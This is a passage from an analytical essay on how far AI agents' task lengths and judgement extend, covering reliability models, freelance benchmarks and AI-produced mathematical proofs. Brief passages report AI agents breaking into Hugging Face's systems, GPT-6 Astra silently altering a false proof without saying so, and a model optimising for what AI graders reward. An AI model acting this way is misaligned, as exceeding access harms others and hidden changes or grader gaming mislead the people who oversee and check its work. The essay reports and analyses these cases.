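The same formula describes radioactive decay, with *T* as the half-life. Solving it for the length at which the agent reaches a success rate *s* gives

*t* = *T* × log₂(1/*s*)

On this model, if an agent's 50% horizon is *T*, its 80% horizon is 0.32 *T* and its 99% horizon is 0.0145 *T*, or about *T*/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will reach any given length about six months after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon will reach it 22 months after.

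OpenAI's data can be used to test whether agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. If the two-to-four-hour tasks typically take three hours and the longer ones take six, each longer task is equivalent to two three-hour stretches. A constant failure rate would then give an October success rate of 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, on the longer tasks, but the observed rate was 35%. In March, the predicted rate was 5% and the observed rate was 13%. Agents therefore did much better on the longer tasks than they would have with a constant failure rate.

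Ord has since changed his mind for a similar reason. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, now thinks that the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task proceeds. Agents then do better than his first model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on tasks below it. A common way to allow for this is the Weibull curve, which adds an exponent *K* to the formula:

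*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*K*)

With *K* = 1 the failure rate is constant, and with *K* below 1 it falls over time. OpenAI's two October figures imply a *K* of about 0.43 and the two March figures about 0.47. Both values are well below 1, and the gap looks much the same in both months.

This could be because agents that get through the first hour have understood the task and rarely go wrong afterwards. It could also be because each kind of task has its own constant failure rate, and agents are much better at some kinds than at others. Suppose agents succeed on 83% of one kind of three-hour task and 9% of another, and each kind makes up half the total. The average is 46%. At six hours, the two rates fall to 69% and 1%, and the average is 35%, which matches OpenAI's October figures. The rates in OpenAI's own table range from 79% to 25%, so differences between kinds of work probably explain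 a good part of the result. Researchers may also hand over a six-hour task only when it is of a suitable kind, such as watching a training run, which takes a person six hours but is never especially hard.

If failures were random slips, trying again would help a great deal. With a 46% chance of success each time, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed in 71% of cases. In the example with two kinds of task, a second attempt raises the rate only to 57%, because most of the remaining failures are on work that the agent cannot do. Splitting a project into shorter pieces has the same limit. It gives people more chances to catch slips, but it doesn't remove a piece of inference code that agents usually get wrong.

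### Naam's gap

Naam's critique of the benchmark charts rests on the 80% horizon in real work, which Naam puts at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. For models of the same strength, the charts suggest horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. Researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, or the agent's tools break, and Naam does not want to count such failures against the model. If one task in ten is impossible as stated, even a perfect agent scores 90%, and an agent that solves 80% of the possible tasks scores 72%. Naam finds that his conclusions depend little on this correction. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the difference between 16 minutes and nine minutes does not show which company has the better agents.

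Part of the gap may come from differences in how well the people being timed know the work. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to a project, and as Naam acknowledges, METR estimated that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code, that difference could account for a factor of up to ten, leaving a factor of about three to be explained by missing background, untidy systems and tasks without a clear right answer. If the estimates refer to newcomers, the whole factor of 33 needs another explanation.

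The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain, because Naam estimates these models' time horizons from their Epoch Capabilities Index scores, using the five-point rule, rather than using measured horizons. On METR's old tasks, the longest 80% horizon is Mythos Preview's four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine. The models of autumn 2026 are stronger than Mythos Preview, so the gap at OpenAI is probably more than 15-fold, but how much more depends on the conversion.

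Even a gap of this size only delays the forecasts if it stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach any given level on real work about 18 months after reaching it on benchmarks, and at seven months per doubling the delay would be just under three years. Using a factor of 15 instead would shorten the 18-month delay to 14 months. Naam makes the same point when he writes that exponential change eats up discrepancies like this. He also notes that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real horizons by a factor of more than 100, which is still fewer than seven doublings.

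### Whether real work improves more slowly

Naam's second claim, that the gap is widening, would matter far more than his first if it is right. His evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implies. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes 9.3 doublings. That would take 33 months, until the middle of 2029, if each doubling took 3.6 months, but nearly 15 years if each took 19 months.

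Four months is a very short period to detect such a difference. Had OpenAI's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have risen from a little over seven minutes in June to 16 minutes in October. Naam's claim therefore depends on whether the June figure was seven minutes or, say, twelve. A modest change in the tasks researchers delegated could produce a difference of that size. So could OpenAI's requirement, from 7 August, that researchers run its new Astra model in more secure research environments, which may have kept its best agent out of some of the work.

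The November report also can't be compared directly with the September report, because it no longer counts successes with human help. If agents succeeded at 40% of long tasks and half of those successes involved help, the unaided rate would be 20%. A chart that switched measures in August would then show the success rate halving even though performance had not changed. Comparing the November report's own figures for March and October avoids this problem. Naam mentions the updated methodology, and his period from June to October falls within the November report's longer series.

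The published percentages allow a rough check of the growth rate. METR's S-shaped curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness, so the success rates at about three and six hours are enough to determine each month's curve.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

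At 80% success, the October horizon is close to Naam's 16 minutes and has grown as slowly since March as he says. At 50%, however, it doubled in about five months, which is slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run trend of seven months. OpenAI's agents apparently became much better at long tasks but improved little on short ones, where they still fail too often to work unsupervised.

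The 80% row is also much less certain than the 50% row. Agents succeeded at 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of the longer ones, so an 80% horizon of 17 minutes lies far outside the range of the two measurements. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the fitted curve would have been steeper, the 80% horizon would have been 30 minutes, and its doubling time would have been six months instead of 19. A slightly worse result on long tasks would have made progress look three times as fast, which suggests that two points are too few to show how fast the 80% horizon is growing. Naam worked from OpenAI's more detailed monthly data, so his estimate may be less fragile, but it still covers only one company and four months.

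OpenAI's data provide much stronger evidence for a large gap between benchmark results and real work than for a widening one. Another year of figures calculated in the same way, preferably with the success rate for each kind of task at each length, would show whether the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability is growing at a fraction of the benchmark rate. Until then, it is reasonable to add at least 18 months to the benchmark dates for AI research, and the delay could be much longer for work that has to succeed nearly every time.

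### Paid freelance and professional work

AI companies may not be typical employers, because their staff know agents better than almost anyone and much of their work is programming, where the models are strongest. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed, tests agents on work that clients buy from freelancers, including architecture, 3D modelling, video, audio, graphic design and data analysis.

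The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the human work behind them at over 6,000 hours, so the average project took about 25 hours and was worth $600. An agent must carry out each project from beginning to end. Three human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it, using a three-point scale (fails, meets or exceeds the standard). The majority decides. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, so the scores do not depend much on one person's taste.

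The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best rate was 16.1%, or about 39 projects, by July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved that rate, ahead of the company's Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra.

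A sixfold rise in nine months resembles the steep growth on the benchmark charts, but it may come partly from pass-or-fail scoring, which can make steady progress look sudden. An agent gets no credit for work that is almost good enough, because a client will not pay for a floor plan with one room missing. Once agents are close to the standard, a small improvement can make many more projects pass. Scale Labs therefore also has reviewers compare pairs of AI deliverables, which can show progress on projects that still fail.

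Fable 5's score of 16.1% is perhaps more informative than the growth. A curve through Mythos Preview's benchmark horizons at 50% and 80% predicts a success rate of 39% on tasks of 25 hours, while the curve fitted to OpenAI's October data predicts 17%. The second prediction is close to Fable 5's score, but this may be luck, since the models, the work and the judges all differ, and the projects vary in length around an average of 25 hours. The freelance results give no reason to think that AI research is unusually hard for agents, or that benchmark horizons transfer better to other work.

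GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers more conventional office work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and involve producing documents such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Experienced professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Unlike a time horizon, the score measures how often they rate the model's finished product as at least equal to the expert's, but it does not cover the work of finding out what to produce.

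Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that improve on both benchmarks to become more useful in practice. However, they do not think high scores would show that AI can take over whole digital professions, because the benchmark tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. For example, the Remote Labor Index would test a freelance architect's drawings, but her work also includes talking clients out of bad ideas, noticing when a site survey is out of date, and deciding which jobs to turn down.

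## Checking what an open-ended goal demands beyond a long task

Benchmarks don't test parts of the architect's job because someone has already decided what the agent should produce. A system with an open-ended goal would have to decide that on its own. "Find a better battery chemistry" is a good test case because many laboratories are pursuing that goal and it can take them years.

### What the battery search requires

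Pursuing an open-ended goal requires at least six abilities: choosing a problem worth solving, judging progress without quick feedback, learning on the job and remembering what was learned, finding money and help, noticing that the goal was badly defined, and knowing when to stop.

The word "better" doesn't specify which problem to solve. An aircraft needs a light battery, while a battery for the electricity grid can be heavy but must be cheap and last for many years. The system then has to decide whether to improve a lithium cell that already works or try a cheaper metal such as sodium. The right choice depends on what other laboratories are doing and what a few years of work could realistically achieve. METR's task writers make all such choices in advance. Lee points out that at work it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing.

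Suppose the system chooses a sodium cell for the grid. If charging and discharging each take three hours, a test of 1,000 cycles lasts 250 days. The system can't wait that long after every change to the recipe, so it has to rely on early signs, such as the capacity a cell loses in its first 50 cycles, which take less than two weeks. Some cells fade slowly for months and then fail suddenly, so the system also has to judge how reliable those signs are.

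A chemist who has built 300 failed cells knows which supplier's powder tends to be damp and which odd result was probably caused by a bad seal. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it has to record what it learns during the project in notes and reread them later. Software can search notes much faster than a chemist can search her memory, but the notes contain only what seemed worth recording, and the damp powder may not have seemed important until the tenth failure.

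The system also needs money for test equipment, a manufacturer willing to make a trial batch and people to assemble the cells. METR's tasks provide little evidence about whether a model could arrange this. According to METR's own description, quoted by Witkin, none of its original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalised mistakes, whereas a mistake that starts a fire in the battery laboratory could end the programme.

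Halfway through a project, the system may find that its sponsor asked for the wrong thing. Suppose the sponsor asked for a new battery chemistry to make solar storage cheaper. If most of the cost lies in casing and installation, a new chemistry will hardly help. A good employee would go back and explain this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from autumn 2026, has trouble with a much simpler version of the problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected users' reactions to it, concludes that it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

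A coding agent can stop when its tests pass, but a battery researcher in the eighth disappointing month has no such signal and may be wrong either to continue or to give up. The company Every, whose 30-person team tries new models on its own work, found that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped too soon when it had to build software from start to finish.

A system could have a time horizon of a year and still lack most of these abilities. If it spent that year on one well-specified proof, it would need a good memory, but someone else would have chosen the problem, and it could stop once the proof checker accepted the proof.

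### A long goal as a tree of short tasks

People who expect longer tasks to lead to open-ended goals can reply that a year's work is done in smaller pieces. A manager splits the battery programme into projects on the electrodes, the electrolyte and testing, then splits those into tasks as short as four hours, such as plotting the capacity loss of last week's cells. One person's working year of about 2,000 hours becomes 500 four-hour tasks. If agents can do these tasks reliably, and other agents can assign them and assemble the results, no single agent needs a time horizon of a year.

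Whether this works depends heavily on checking. Suppose an agent completes each part correctly with probability *p*. A checker catches a share *k* of the faulty parts and sends them back for another attempt, and it never rejects good work. The share of accepted parts that are faulty is then

*f* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *k*))

and the chance that all *n* parts are sound is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table uses agents that succeed 80% of the time and a project of 500 parts.

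| Faulty parts that the checker catches | Accepted parts that are faulty | Chance that all 500 parts are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | practically zero |
| 90% | 2.4% | less than 0.001% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 29% |
| 99.9% | 0.025% | 88% |

The agents are the same in every row. With a nearly perfect checker, mediocre agents can produce a year of sound work. Without any checker, even agents that succeed at 99% of the parts would complete all 500 correctly less than 1% of the time. The calculation is too severe in assuming that a single bad part ruins the project. A real battery programme can survive many wasted weeks, though a wrong conclusion about why cells fail could misdirect all the work that follows.

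Sceptics reply that the hard skill is splitting the goal and judging the parts. Screening 10,000 candidate electrolytes splits easily, but METR would not count it as a long task. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Finding out why sodium cells fail is similar. Nobody can list all 500 tasks in January, because what the researchers find inside the cells in March determines what they should do in April. Some agent has to keep revising the tree of tasks, which requires the same abilities that the tree was supposed to make unnecessary.

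Judging the parts is difficult even in programming, where automatic tests are available. SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems on real problems from open-source software projects. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of such projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. An AI manager that relied on those tests would have accepted these unsuitable changes.

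Researchers met the same difficulty when they gave investigative work to agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, found these agents' output often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. Experienced people had set the tasks, so the problems can't have come from an AI manager dividing the work badly.

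There is also evidence that agents can already do some of the splitting and supervising in the tree, at least when a person has chosen the problem and will look at the result. Several users quoted by Zvi find GPT-6.2 Astra frustrating to work with directly, so they have another AI model direct it. That model gives Astra a limited assignment and keeps it on task. One user considers this well worth the effort for difficult science, mathematics and engineering.

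### What human organisations show

Human organisations seem to support the decomposition argument. Companies develop new batteries even though most of their employees have a manager who assigns their work, and few could found and run a large company alone. An organisation could therefore operate without direction even if it includes agents that need it.

But employees do more than their assigned tasks. A technician who has to test forty cells will mention that the thermometer is broken, or ask why anyone is still testing a recipe that failed last month. Trade unions sometimes exploit this by telling members to "work to rule", which means doing exactly what their instructions require and nothing else. This can slow a workplace badly, because no instructions cover everything the work needs.

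The comparison also understates how well people can work on their own. Managers spend part of their time keeping staff motivated and settling conflicts of interest, so having a manager does not prove that an employee can't plan. Many people who take direction at work raise children, save for retirement or write a doctoral thesis with little supervision. An agent that loses track of a project without regular correction is limited in a way that these people are not.

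In an organisation, a few people can supply most of the direction. Suppose a battery company has five people who decide what to work on and 200 who carry it out. Agents might take over the work of the 200 long before any system could replace the five. For the company to run on its own, Premise 3, that skill on well-specified tasks carries over to open-ended goals, would have to hold only for the few agents that replaced the five. That makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it is still needed. If people keep the five jobs, the company may become much more productive without running autonomously. The five may also have more to do than before, since the 200 people used to catch many of one another's mistakes.

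### METR's tests of judgement

In its November 2026 update, METR tested judgement directly, using tasks relevant to automating AI research. One task was to design new AI evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Doing this well requires picking something worth measuring, finding tasks that reveal it and foreseeing how another model might pass by cheating. This is fairly similar to choosing a problem in the battery search and deciding which early signs to trust.

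METR researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), another summary of the MIT Technology Review article. In a second test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models had improved at designing evaluations, however. METR rated newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A model could reach the bar without producing anything useful, possibly because the bar requires only competent work, while a useful evaluation must also measure something METR wants to know and can't already measure.

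Newsroom America does not report how many designs METR scored. If METR scored ten and found none useful, the models' true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With 100 designs, the limit would be 3%. A comparison with human designs would also help, because METR's staff might reject most of what outside researchers propose too. The philosophy test does have a human comparison, but philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the scoring presumably relies on other people's judgement. Some of the models' apparent errors could therefore be disagreements with the scorers.

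Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". They also tested only public models. Anthropic had finished training three newer internal models by October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and these may have better judgement. Matt Putz, who also contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sceptics can't show that judgement is improving slowly, and optimists can't extrapolate from "clearly below" to "borderline above", because nobody knows how far apart the two ratings are.

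The TasteVal benchmark gives a more favourable result. It is meant to measure "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth doing, and GPT-6.2 Astra set a new record on it, above the earlier trend. Zvi suspects that TasteVal mainly measures skill at designing experiments, and reports that the writer Gwern found serious problems with it. The model may also have seen some of the answers before the test. METR's evaluation-design test seems to be better evidence, because the designs were judged by the kind of people who would have to use them.

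### Why training works best where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning explains much of the difference between coding and judgement. In a common version, a model makes several attempts at the same problem and a checker scores each one. Training makes attempts that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The method needs a reliable way to score attempts, but it doesn't need a worked solution.

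Unreliable scores harm training most on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. With a perfect checker, training reinforces only correct attempts. If the checker also passes 10% of the wrong attempts, about 11 attempts in every 100 pass and only one of them is correct. Training then mostly teaches the model to produce wrong answers that pass.

How quickly a result can be checked matters as well. A one-minute software test can run 360,000 times in a row during the 250 days of a single battery test. A laboratory can test many cells side by side, but it can't use the final results to choose the next batch until the tests end. Newsroom America mentions choosing a new research direction as another case where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

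AI models can get very far in mathematics when a machine can check the answer. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Their proof was 17.4 million lines long, too long for a person to sensibly check by reading, but it was written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines. The same newsletter describes AI models as still remarkably bad at writing, which no software can reliably score. Proving the Riemann Hypothesis also took extraordinary skill at solving a problem but little skill at choosing one, because mathematicians had agreed for generations that it was worth proving.

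When a reliable check is slow, researchers can use a simulation instead, as Zeng and colleagues did for business decisions. A chemist can also calculate some properties of a material before making it. But if the calculation leaves out the side reactions that ruin real cells, a system trained on it will favour materials that work only on the computer.

Another substitute is a grader, a person or a second AI model, that scores work against written criteria. This extends reinforcement learning to essays, plans and research proposals, but it also rewards work that merely impresses the grader. Zvi thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and that this often differs from what the user intended. A grader might rate such a model's battery proposal above every alternative even if pursuing it would waste two years.

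Developers may also be able to train models to report when they have not solved a problem. In a forum discussion begun by yrimon, commenters consider a developer's claim that a new model does this and would help with reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions are hard to verify. The reasoning makes sense, because a model can learn from its own output, or from another agent's report, only if it can identify which parts are reliable. But the commenters offer no test results, and their best reason for believing the claim is that the developers are probably not lying.

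### Whether the missing skills will arrive anyway

Lists of things that AI can't do have become outdated. In 2021, language models could write little more than short pieces of code and often got arithmetic wrong. Five years later, they were writing most of the code at some companies and proving new theorems. People who expected models to improve only at what they already did well would have failed to predict most of this progress. In December 2026, after unexpected advances in code-breaking, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that anyone who says AI will do only a fixed list of things "is reasoning from a bad premise". On this view, AI should be expected to gain the six abilities too.

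Measurements outside programming give this argument some support. A follow-up to METR's original study found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, than for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly (METR, 2026). But METR had also found similar exponential trends across fields. If visual computer use improves as fast as programming, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap amounts to a delay of 19 to 24 months. By the end of 2026, users were already recommending GPT-6.2 Astra for visual computer use.

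However, rapid progress on some skills is poor evidence about skills that are hard to train. Programming and mathematics have automatic checks, and people can usually see at once whether a click on a website had the right effect. There is no such quick check on the choice of a battery chemistry. Progress on the two kinds of skill can also differ within a single model. Users praised GPT-6.2 Astra's mathematics, while Every called the model a real step back for writing.

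AI can learn some skills without a reliable check, though. Chatbots learned to hold a conversation and follow loosely worded requests mainly by imitating human text and learning from people's ratings. Both methods could help with judgement too, but people write far more about their results than about the projects they considered and rejected, and someone who rates a research plan today may not know for years whether the rating was right.

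For these reasons, it seems unwise to treat any of the six abilities as permanently out of reach, or to predict when models will gain them by extending METR's trend for software tasks. METR's test of evaluation design tracks one of these abilities more directly, and models improved on it noticeably in a year. If METR's staff began to use evaluations that a model had designed without help, that would be better evidence of judgement than another famous proof.

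## Judging whether a system runs scientific research

Designing a useful test is only one part of research. An AI system can do one part very well while people do the rest, and an announcement that it "solved" or "discovered" something rarely makes clear who did what. One way to find out is to split the work into stages and check whether the system or people did each one.

Suppose an agronomist wants to know why wheat yields less beside a hedge. The table divides her study into six stages and lists the evidence that would show that an AI system had done each stage in her place.

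| Stage | In the hedge study | Evidence that a system did it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why does wheat yield less beside a hedge? | People assigned it crop science, not hedges |
| Hypothesis | The hedge's roots take the water | The idea is in its records before anyone suggested it |
| Experiment or proof | Cut the roots beside half the plots | It planned the trenches, even if people dug them |
| Analysis | Work out how much of the difference comes from shade | Nobody corrected its calculations |
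| Checking | Repeat the study on another farm | It found its own mistakes before outsiders did |
| Acceptance | Other agronomists rely on the result | Specialists with no stake in the system use the result |

A system would be running research autonomously if it chose its own questions within a broad field and carried out the first five stages by itself for months. Acceptance is not part of this test because it depends on other researchers.

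A system does not count as running research on its own if people help it during the project, but it can build on earlier researchers' work, as every scientist does. Its failed attempts also matter, because if it writes 1,000 papers and its owners publish the ten that convince them, the owners have done much of the checking.

### Open problems under a fixed budget

Mathematics suits AI systems well because it needs no laboratory and software can check a proof. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), they had made significant autonomous contributions to mathematical research by July 2026. But announced successes are little guide to how often systems fail. By the start of August, OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical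 computer science*, pointed out that the company did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If there were 90 such failures, the average cost per solved problem would be up to $20,000.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts the failures by giving every model one attempt at each of the same 68 problems, with $300 and 72 hours per problem. The problems come from the work of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website about these questions, chose the 68 from the 652 still open in August 2026. He chose only problems for which a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%.

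According to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the model works without a network connection but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must submit a complete proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate program checks it. Astra therefore had no human help in deciding whether a statement was true or in proving it. However, people had already chosen the problems, approved their exact wording and judged them worth solving.

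The low score partly reflects the small budget. By 29 October, after about two months, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of those solutions came in one large release by OpenAI, which used a stronger, unreleased model, so the comparison does not show how much a bigger budget alone would have helped Astra.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann Hypothesis

OpenAI spent far more than $300 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The equations are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth in the equations or can reach infinite speed, which they call a blow-up. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had proved that a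 blow-up is possible.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what people contributed. Staff began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They told some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. In response, staff moved agents from the other prize problems and gave them this solution to build on. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. It finished about 88 hours after staff launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

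The agents found the proof, but people directed the research by choosing the problem, moving resources to it when it looked promising and combining the work of separate groups. Much of this looks easy to automate, since staff already used an AI tool to combine the ideas. Still, nobody will know how much the human decisions mattered until someone repeats the project without them. The project also lasted only four days, so it is weak evidence about whether the agents could direct themselves for months.

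The agents also relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The pair's method builds a blow-up by combining an infinite sequence of smooth layers. In their version, the outside force that stirs the fluid was not smooth enough to meet the prize conditions, so the remaining step was to make it smooth. Relying on this method makes the agents' result less original, but it does not make them less autonomous. OpenAI's own paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together, as the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes.

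Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked more closely with Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps in areas where Alpöge was not an expert, and he conceded that his summary of them "might make zero sense". In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The project needed an expert at the start, but by the end he could no longer correct the work. If that becomes common, people will still be planning research long after they stop correcting it.

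### What a formal check settles

Alpöge released his proof as Lean code, without an ordinary paper, so confidence in his result depends on the software. A small program called the kernel checks the proof, and a step cannot pass just by sounding convincing. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel, which is completely literal, with an AI model, which works statistically.

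Even so, someone has to examine what the kernel has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes the tests that AI-written code should pass. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four of them to Alpöge's code, which passed them all within a day of its release:

1. The formal statement is the right one. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined.
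2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the statement in Mathlib with the theorem that Alpöge proved.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in Lean's kernel. He published two reports on such flaws in August. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them under heavy supervision, along with a proof that the checker's method never accepts a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Another is the same checker written in a different programming language, which protects against faults in the software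 that runs the first.

The Riemann Hypothesis was an easy case for the first test because Mathlib already contained its statement. A newer subject may require definitions that no expert has examined, and a mistake in one of them can make a deep theorem trivial. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues fear that a rush to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026).

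A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. When *x* is at least −1, *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is at least zero, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, which equals −1 when *x* is zero, and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who saw only that the code had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

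The same researchers found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one place, the paper states a bound that requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code proves a weaker bound that requires five. The researchers say only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore casts little doubt on the blow-up. It is a bigger problem for mathematicians who want to reuse the method, because they would learn it from the paper.

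OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. On 12 November, Xena reported that nobody had yet tested this code systematically. Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code had already been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but readers had had only about five weeks to look for errors. The release shows that a model can write a very large number of proofs, but how many are correct and interesting remains uncertain.

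Outsiders have paid more attention to the famous problems. The table gives their verdicts as of late November 2026, taken from Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Yang–Mills theory, in the second row, is the set of equations physicists use to describe every fundamental force except gravity.

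| Claim | Outside confirmation | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force (OpenAI, September) | The Clay Institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" | Clay's full review |
| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound (OpenAI, October) | Five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied | The 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released |
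| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and proof | A written proof that people can follow |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | None | Numerical data for a key step |

Clay will not award the prize until a solution has been in print for two years and has won general acceptance. In early December it had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize for a proof that relied so heavily on Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

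### Machine-learning research

Agents can carry out machine-learning experiments without a laboratory because the experiments run on computers. But no program can certify that a finding is interesting or that the evidence supports it, so Kirgis and colleagues relied on human judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the researchers who wrote the papers assess the results. The papers were unpublished, so the answers could not have been in the agents' training data.

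Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome, so the weakness does not seem specific to one company's model. Since the agents could do the engineering, the difficulty probably lay in choosing experiments, interpreting their results or deciding what to claim. A similar weakness in judgement appeared in METR's evaluation-design test.

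Two rejections are weak evidence, though. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submitted papers, so judges as strict as the conference would reject two ordinary human papers about 56% of the time. The original authors may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. A fairer comparison would give the same questions to human researchers, without telling the judges which results came from agents. Even a success would cover only part of the checklist, because people supplied the questions.

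### Laboratory science

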